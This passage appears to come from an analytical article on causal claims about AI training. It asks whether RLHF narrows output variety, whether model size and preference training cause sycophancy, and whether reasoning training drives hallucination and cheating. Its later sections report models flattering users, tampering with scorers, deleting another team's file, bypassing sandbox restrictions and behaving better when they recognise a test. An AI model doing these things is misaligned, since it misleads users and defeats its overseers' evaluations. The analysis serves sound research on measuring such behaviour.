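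In an invented example, RLHF has no effect on how varied a model's answers are. Ten of twenty models are repetitive, ten are varied, and five in each group had RLHF. A researcher lacks records for four of the models and guesses wrong on all four, labeling two repetitive models as having had RLHF and two varied models as not having had it. The labels then show RLHF in seven of the repetitive models but only three of the varied ones, so RLHF appears to make answers less varied.

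| | Repetitive | Varied | Share repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled RLHF | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Labelled no RLHF | 3 | 7 | 30% |

The risk ratio is now 2.3 and the E-value is 4.1, although there is no effect and no confounder. The only way to guard against this is to check the training records, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

Researchers continued to compare OpenAI's models after the correction. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories from three of them and concluded that successive versions of GPT-3 had become less able to write as different authors. The comparison is better evidence that this ability declined than of why it declined.

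### RLHF and supervised fine-tuning from the same model

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems, because the researchers know what they did to the model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) cited janus's post as speculation and tested the idea in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then trained that model further with RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each of the two models wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

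The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no clear difference. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also more alike, but by much less. The trends were the same in five sizes of another model, OPT, so they don't depend on one base model.

The researchers also used the reward model without reinforcement learning. They had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. On the measures of wording and meaning, these summaries were about as varied across posts as those of the fine-tuned model, or more so. So the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resembled one another.

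In this experiment, strengthening the KL penalty reduced both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. According to the follow-up's argument, it should have preserved variety.

The result may not extend to ordinary chat. In initial tests on models trained to follow instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspected that their measures, which suit short texts, worked badly on long answers.

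Their comparison also doesn't show what supervised fine-tuning does to a base model, because the fine-tuned model was the baseline. Conference slides by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, nevertheless cite the study for the claim that supervised fine-tuning does not reduce variety.

### Variety after each training stage

The published OLMo checkpoints make it possible to measure that missing step. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten answers to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after each training stage. They then measured how surprising the last answer was to a separate base model that had processed the other nine. If the answers are alike, the last one is not very surprising. The score gives less weight to implausible text so that gibberish doesn't count as variety.

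On 150 general prompts, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference training with DPO, and 0.281 after the final reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total drop. On 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers, it accounts for 63 percent.

The text describes the drop from supervised fine-tuning to DPO as statistically significant, but the table for the 150 prompts gives a p-value of 1.0. That figure is probably an error, because a drop averaging 0.675 standard deviations over 150 prompts should give a tiny p-value. Either way, these tests compare prompts, not training runs, and each stage was run only once.

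Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of OLMo 3 models that share one base model. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering, the Instruct line answers directly, and the RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For 15 tasks, the researchers measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

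The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety. Because the two studies measure variety differently, the rows are more useful for seeing where each line loses variety than for judging which line loses the most.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58% |
| OLMo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
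| OLMo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines used the same three methods but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the Think line's fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models and the Instruct line's came from several sources. But the starting points also differed, because Instruct fine-tuning began from the Think model after that model's own fine-tuning. Instruct fine-tuning restored a median of 40 percent of the variety the Think model had lost, so supervised fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it.

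The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning can leave most variety intact, but they solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think. Their rewards also came mainly from tasks with checkable answers. RLHF instead rewards answers that people prefer, which may reduce variety more.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Counting only correct answers left less than 10 percent of the loss on one programming test, but 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, which has no correct answer, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, yet those stories were 63 percent less varied in meaning. The Think model's wording became more varied, so a study that measured only vocabulary would have reported the opposite result.

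These checkpoints are also a weak test of the effect of *human* feedback, because much of OLMo 3's preference data did not come from people's choices. Labelling the DPO stage "learning from human feedback" would be a milder version of the 2022 labelling mistake.

### Why raters might favour the familiar

Training with any of these methods can narrow a model if the examples or rewards all favour one side. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) showed this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* using everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They trained models towards one side using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. With every method, the models chose that side more often by default and got worse at arguing for the other side when told to. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made them even worse at arguing for the other side. This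 matches the theory's prediction but differs from the result of the summarisation experiment.

The signal in that experiment was one-sided by design. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that ordinary human ratings have a one-sidedness of their own, because people prefer text that feels familiar. They model the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y)

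Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. RLHF maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best solution is proportional to π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and substituting the reward gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, then γ is above 1, and the training makes the base model's most likely answer even more likely. Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model produces them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With a γ of 2, the shares become 66, 24 and 11 percent. With a γ of 5, the most common joke gets 92 percent, even if no rater thinks it is better than the others.

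*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. But raters may partly have been rewarding clarity, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so neither value can be used directly in γ.

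The theory explains how preference training could make a model's answers less varied, but not why OLMo models lose so much variety before that stage. It also doesn't predict the preference for 97, which was not the number the base model gave most often.

The study's remedy is to ask the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one. In creative writing this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and in one test it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Much of the variety is apparently still in the model, but an ordinary request doesn't bring it out.

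### What survived of the 2022 claim

The original observation mostly holds up. Others reproduced the preference for 97, and supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers plausibly caused it. But some examples were less extreme than they looked. A reader who measured the answers about bugs found that text-davinci-002 began with "Yes" 38 percent of the time and began the evasive reply 36 percent of the time. Asking for a clear and concise answer produced a straightforward one more than 95 percent of the time. The story about the lawyer is even weaker evidence, because a base model often ended it the same way.

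RLHF cannot have directly made text-davinci-002's answers less varied, because the model was not trained with it. RLHF could still have had an indirect effect if text-davinci-002 was trained on answers from earlier models that used it, but only OpenAI's records could confirm this.

Post-training usually makes answers less varied, and the summarisation experiment is good evidence that RLHF can reduce variety further than supervised fine-tuning does. It is much less clear that human feedback is the main cause. In the OLMo models, variety fell most during supervised fine-tuning, and the size of the drop depended heavily on whose answers the model was learning to imitate.

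## Whether larger models and human feedback make assistants flatter users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is true. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in 2022 in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Researchers have since cited the study as evidence that larger models are more sycophantic and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models sycophantic. Its results supported the claim about size much better than the claim about RLHF.

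Perez and colleagues tested models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, after zero to 1,000 steps of RLHF. Each question began with a short biography in which an invented user gave an opinion on politics, philosophy or language processing research. The model then chose between answers, one of which matched the user's opinion. With two options, random choices would match it half the time. The largest models matched it more than 90 percent of the time on the philosophy and language research questions. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none were about as sycophantic as the others.

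Later papers describe the RLHF result inconsistently. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues write in one passage that RLHF increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models, and in another that it did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues write that RLHF neither added nor removed sycophancy.

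### The same questions in three companies' models

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist put the questions about language research to OpenAI's models and found no effect of size on how often they sided with the user. The base model davinci did so 49 percent of the time, and the smaller curie 48 percent. When nostalgebraist repeated the test in 2023, davinci and a newer base model both scored about 54 percent. A reader then tested the base version of GPT-4 and got 57 percent.

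Other researchers suggested reasons why these results differed from Anthropic's. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the matching answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often that answer was the more likely one, but counting gave similar results. Adding a phrase missing from the end of the prompt raised davinci's score by only 3 points. Someone also asked whether Anthropic's supposed base models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not.

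In the original test, two of OpenAI's post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed with the user 95 and 93 percent of the time, respectively. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF, so RLHF was not necessary for a score that high. An earlier model, text-davinci-001, scored only 60 percent, although OpenAI had apparently trained it by the same method as text-davinci-002. The data or the base model may therefore have mattered more than the method.

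Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on all three sets of questions and found that size increased sycophancy. Agreement rose by 19.8 percent (apparently percentage points) from the model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 62 billion, and by another 10.0 from 62 billion to 540 billion. Without the biographies, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched the user's view. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's opinion.

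Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, raised agreement with users by 26.0 in the smallest PaLM model. All the tuned models except the smallest rejected claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time, but they tended to accept these claims when the user professed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with them.

### An effect that varies between families

A rise in agreement from 50 to 90 percent gives a risk ratio of 1.8 and an E-value of 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8), or 3.0. Counting disagreement instead gives a risk ratio of 5 and an E-value of 9.5.

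It is hard to think of a hidden factor that strong within one family, where models of different sizes usually share a developer, a date and most of their data. The most likely one is a training setting that Anthropic changed along with size. Because it would coincide with size, it would need to raise agreement by a factor of only 1.8.

Hidden confounding would mean that size was not what raised agreement in Anthropic's models. The OpenAI result suggests another possibility, which is that size did raise agreement at Anthropic but does so only with certain recipes. Let τ(A) be the true effect of size with Anthropic's recipe and τ(B) its effect with another company's. Someone who applies Anthropic's estimate to the other company makes an error of

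estimate − τ(B) = [estimate − τ(A)] + [τ(A) − τ(B)]

The E-value applies only to the first bracket, which contains the bias from confounding. The second bracket is the variation between model families, which can be large even if Anthropic's estimate is perfect.

Training data could affect whether larger models are more sycophantic. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn sycophancy from online conversations between people who share the same views. If so, a larger model might learn that pattern better, but one trained mostly on arguments between strangers might learn to disagree instead.

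The three families provide a rough idea of how uncertain a prediction for a fourth would be. From smallest to largest model, agreement rose by about 40 points at Anthropic, 30 at Google and 1 at OpenAI, although the ranges of size differed. The average is 24 points and the standard deviation is 20. If these were a random sample of families, the 95 percent prediction interval for another family would be

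24 ± 4.30 × 20 × √(1 + 1/3)

or roughly −76 to +123 points, which rules out nothing. Testing more Anthropic models would not narrow this interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three families.

### Whether people reward agreement

The usual argument for blaming human feedback is that people like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. But the developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so there were none trained without it to compare them with.

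The researchers therefore examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness. A logistic regression then predicted which answer people had preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ converts the total into a probability. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

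Agreement is often the right response, so training a model on human preferences for it doesn't necessarily teach the model to flatter users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

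Sharma and colleagues also tested how optimising for the scores of the reward model behind Claude 2 affects sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat these attribution mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what the user wanted to hear. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

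Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call the earlier evidence "mostly observational" and derive when RLHF should increase sycophancy. In a simple case, the reward model gives every answer that agrees with a user's false belief the same score, and every correction another score. If Δ is the agreeing answer's lead and β is the weight of the KL penalty, ideal RLHF changes the odds of agreement as follows:

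new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time. RLHF raises this to 29 percent if Δ/β is 0.5 and lowers it to 13 percent if Δ/β is −0.5.

The researchers tested public reward models on prompts in which a user expressed a false belief, and agreement scored higher than disagreement on about 30 to 40 percent of them. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence of causation because the researchers used the same model and prompts throughout and changed only the number of answers.

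The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the leads. If Δ/β were 0.5 on 35 percent of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, average agreement in the example would fall from 20 to 19 percent. In the actual experiment, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it was compared with.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjustments to how memory and newer data were used.

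Comparing the two versions removes many of the usual confounders because the same company released them within a short time. But the newer version introduced all the changes at once. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Separating the effects of three changes and their interactions would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination.

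OpenAI also believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. One part of the reward apparently restrained flattery while users' ratings encouraged it, so "human feedback" is too broad a description of the cause. The episode does support the idea that people reward agreement, since users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

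### Reversing the preference labels

Researchers can change one factor at a time in open models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised this rate from 12 to 32 percent.

The researchers then trained two versions on the same prompts and answers. One kept OLMo 3's original labels, which marked the larger Qwen model's answer as the preferred one in each Qwen-written pair, and it gave in 35 percent of the time. For the other, they swapped the labels, and it gave in 0.6 percent of the time. Differences in base model, date or prompts cannot explain this gap.

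The preferred answers endorsed the user's stance 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for the rejected ones, so the preferred answers were not openly sycophantic. Training on them without the rejected answers for contrast produced less than half of the increase.

To find out what the model was learning, the researchers trained 15 student models, each with a different pair of teacher models. The ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates, on a log scale, explained 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. That implies a high robustness value, about 80 percent. But the more sycophantic teachers were often also larger and more capable. The gap in capability could be closely correlated with the gap in sycophancy, and the regression can't show which one the students learned from.

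The effect of preference training also depends on the data. Tülu 3's original DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy, but repeating that stage with answers from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. People did not decide which answer in each Qwen pair was preferred, so the experiments show that preference training can cause sycophancy, but not that human preferences do.

### Where in training the agreement appears

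*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. The table shows how often answers matched the user's view on the questions from Perez and colleagues.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
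| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

The three base models are small but scored well above OpenAI's old ones, possibly because their training text included conversations with chat assistants, which were much rarer when OpenAI trained davinci. After the base stage, OLMo 3's largest increase, nearly 12 points, came during a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, after preference training.

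Yang and colleagues also tested how models respond to pushback on factual answers and whether they give flattering personal advice. Across the three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. On the advice test, scores rose from 41–53 percent in the base models to 75–84 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed them by at most 4 points.

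The choice of test can change the conclusion. On the pushback test, DPO raised OLMo 3's rate only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent, while in the experiment with Qwen teachers, the rate rose from 12 to 32 percent after the same stage. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections, whereas the other study covered a broader set of subjects and used one objection to each answer.

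The results also don't rule out an indirect effect of human feedback, because frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

Yao and colleagues found that two behaviours that researchers often measure as one arise at different stages of training. They tested 13 open models from five lineages, each a base model and its post-trained descendants. A claim placed before a question already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, most base models usually kept it. Post-trained models gave in more often than their base models, even when both had been equally certain of the answer.

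This explains some of the disagreement about training stages, because Perez and colleagues tested responses to opinions stated in advance, while many later studies tested responses to objections. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models differed, since nostalgebraist used some of the same questions as Perez and colleagues.

Counting changed answers can also hide how much a user influences a model. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer against the one the user suggests. They also measure the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A push of 2 makes a model with a lead of 1 switch to the user's answer, but not a model with a lead of 5. Post-training greatly increased the leads, so models could change their answers less often even though the suggestion pushed them just as hard.

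They also tested larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with up to 72 billion parameters. Their findings about the push held at every size, and they saw no sign of the steep rise that Perez and colleagues had found at Anthropic.

In some released models, larger size seems to go with giving in to objections more often. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* compares ten models. The larger ones often had higher rates, and Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Every model had initially answered all the questions correctly, so the gap is not due to the small model knowing fewer of the answers. The E-value is 44.5, but with only one model at each size, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of any difference in how Alibaba post-trained the two. A controlled test would need to give models of several sizes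 the same post-training, in more than one model family.

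## Whether training for reasoning makes models invent facts or cheat

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to results that pass the check more likely.

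If the checker used in training grades only the final result, a model can learn to guess when it doesn't know the answer. It can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Comparisons of released models seem to show both behaviors, but are poor evidence that training for reasoning caused them.

### Three models that were all trained to reason

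In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with an earlier model, o1, on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people. The rate of invented facts, or hallucinations, was 16 percent for o1, 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini.

News outlets reported that the new models hallucinated more than the old one, as in Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. Some researchers claimed more broadly that reasoning models tend to hallucinate more than models without reasoning training. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) cites OpenAI for this claim.

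The system card can't support that statement, because o1 is also a reasoning model. OpenAI trained the whole series with large-scale reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, so the comparison includes no model without this training. At most, it could show the effect of more reasoning training or of a different kind.

The risk ratio for inventing facts is 33/16, or 2.1, for o3 compared with o1, which gives an E-value of 3.5. For o4-mini compared with o1, the ratio is 3 and the E-value is 5.4. Calculating the ratios instead from the questions on which the models invented nothing lowers the E-values to 1.8 and 2.6.

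OpenAI had also published PersonQA rates for two models without reasoning training, and *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) reports those rates.

| Model | Trained for reasoning | Rate of invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 19% |
| GPT-4o | No | 30% |
| o3 | Yes | 33% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 48% |

Reasoning models have both the lowest and the highest rates of invented facts in the table. A researcher who happened to compare o1 with GPT-4o would conclude that reasoning training nearly halves the rate. The E-value for that conclusion is 3.2, almost as high as the 3.5 for the opposite conclusion.

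The rates come from different system cards, and OpenAI notes that figures for live models such as o1 can shift slightly because it retests their latest versions. Outsiders also can't easily check the rates, because PersonQA is an internal test and Willison (2025) could find no further details about it.

The ranking can also change with the test. A public leaderboard on Hugging Face measures how often models invent details when summarising about 1,000 documents. The rate was 1.5 percent for GPT-4o, 1.2 percent for GPT-4.5 and 0.8 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. Summarising a supplied document requires much less recall of facts than answering questions about people, so reasoning training could plausibly help with one task and harm the other.

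### More answers, right and wrong

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because small models know less about the world. It also observed that o3 made more claims than o1, so it made both more correct claims and more false ones. OpenAI did not claim to know why and called for more research.

The published rates show how large this difference may have been. If both rates are shares of all questions, the rest must be questions a model declined to answer or answered without a definite claim.

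| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Invented | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Invented, as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |

For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Among the answers given, o3's were only 1.4 times as likely to be wrong as o1's, which lowers the E-value from 3.5 to 2.2. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions where o1 also answered most of the time, the hallucination rates were 51 percent for o3 and 44 percent for o1, giving an E-value of 1.6.

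Reasoning training may have taught o3 to guess, in which case its willingness to answer is a mediator and so part of the training's effect. But OpenAI may instead have made o3 more willing to answer in some other stage of post-training, in which case that willingness is a confounder. The published scores can't distinguish between the two cases.

Size is easier to classify because a developer chooses it before reasoning training begins. The models may also differ in their base models and training data. OpenAI built o3 and o4-mini to use tools such as web search while reasoning. Developers may put less effort into teaching a model to admit ignorance if it can usually look things up.

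### When a guess costs nothing

Suppose the checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing pays even when *p* is 1 percent. If each wrong answer instead costs *c* points, guessing earns

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when *p* is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right.

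Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a penalty to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer.

One of these problems gives the average of the numbers left after one is erased from a list of consecutive integers, but doesn't say where the list starts. A model with the ordinary training assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

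The training made all four models less likely to refuse such questions, in some cases by more than 80 percent. This is better evidence than the PersonQA comparison because it compares each model with itself before the training. But it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of training on thousands of problems that all have answers.

To address this, the researchers repeated the training after replacing 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows how often the models then refused unanswerable questions.

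| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Facts, ordinary training | Facts, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Differences in developer, date or base model cannot explain these gaps. In the three larger models, the gaps are also far bigger than the 7.7-point difference between random seeds in the Greek reasoning models. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 5 points on four of the five tests and by up to 10 points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems.

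"Training for reasoning" therefore covers treatments with different effects. With the same method and nearly the same data, models almost never refused if training never rewarded refusing, but usually refused if it sometimes did. The effect of rewarding refusal also depends on the model, since the smallest one barely learned to refuse in mathematics.

The experiment doesn't directly explain the PersonQA scores, because PersonQA questions do have answers. Suppose *u* is the probability that a problem is unanswerable and *p* is the model's chance of solving an answerable one. With the mixed data, the average reward is (1 − *u*)*p* for answering and *u* for refusing. If *p* is 50 percent, refusing has the higher average reward once *u* is above a third. But when *u* is zero, answering is better however small *p* is. This reward therefore trains a model to recognise impossible questions, but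 not to admit that it doesn't know a real person's birthplace.

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Differences between released models are much larger for cheating. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often models cheat when working as agents, which means carrying out tasks in several steps with access to tools. A model's score is the share of its runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models.

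*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the first contrast alongside two contrasts between models from the same developer.

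| Models compared | Cheating rates | Risk ratio | E-value for cheating | E-value for not cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.9% and 0.8% | 64 | 127 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon | 62.8% and 8.0% | 7.9 | 15 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.1% and 4.1% | 3.4 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Counting cheating runs makes the contrast between Grok and Astra look most robust, but counting honest runs makes the contrast between the two Google models look most robust. Odds ratios avoid this problem because swapping the outcomes only inverts them. The odds ratio is 129 for Grok and Astra and 19 for the Google models.

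The figure of 127 also depends on Astra's very low cheating rate. An average of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios could mean that Astra cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario and never in the others. Cheating in one more run would double its rate and reduce the E-value to 63. The rates for other models are considerably uncertain too. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

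But even exact rates would not show which training choice was responsible. Grok and Astra may differ in the amount of reinforcement learning, the number of flaws in the training tasks, the later safety training or the staff who checked the results. There is only one model on each side, as in the comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002, so neither E-value can isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

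Comparing two Google models removes differences between companies, but Neon and Flash belong to different generations. Flash is also Google's label for its faster, cheaper models. Within the Gemini 4 generation, rates ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, so even models with much in common can have rates that differ by more than a factor of two.

The contrast between the Claude models has a similar problem. After a series of security incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that it was also expanding its alignment training. As with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

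The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has made a causal claim based on such comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect how much models cheat, and that capability alone does not explain it. The claim about capability is easier to defend, because if similarly capable models cheat at very different rates, something else must matter. That other factor could be training data or the ability to recognise a test, rather than training techniques.

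Measurement could also contribute. The institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in test records, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed their test environment's restrictions. Suppose two models both cheat in 20 percent of runs, but the monitor catches 90 percent of one model's cheating and 45 percent of the other's. The measured rates would be 18 and 9 percent, with an E-value of 3.4, even though the models cheat equally often and there is no confounder.

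### The same model in a different test

Small changes to a situation can greatly alter how often a model cheats in it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a scenario built to tempt them. Some runs added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
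|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the extra line and 7.6 times as often with it. If the newer model is better at recognising tests, comparing the two could therefore exaggerate any improvement in honesty. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the line was tried in just one environment.

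Benchmarks also give different results for the same models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, 4.1 percent. On peralice's benchmark, which was still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. The risk ratio is 1 on the first benchmark and 3 on the second, so the E-value rises from 1 to 5.4 without any change in how Anthropic trained the models.

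METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested, according to Forkast. On Gray Swan's test, the later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 percent of runs. OpenAI may have greatly reduced cheating between the two models, but the tests differ too much to show it.

Even one evaluator's average can hide wide variation between tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, METR found that o3 cheated in roughly 1 percent of all attempts. But when the task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing how the program measured time.

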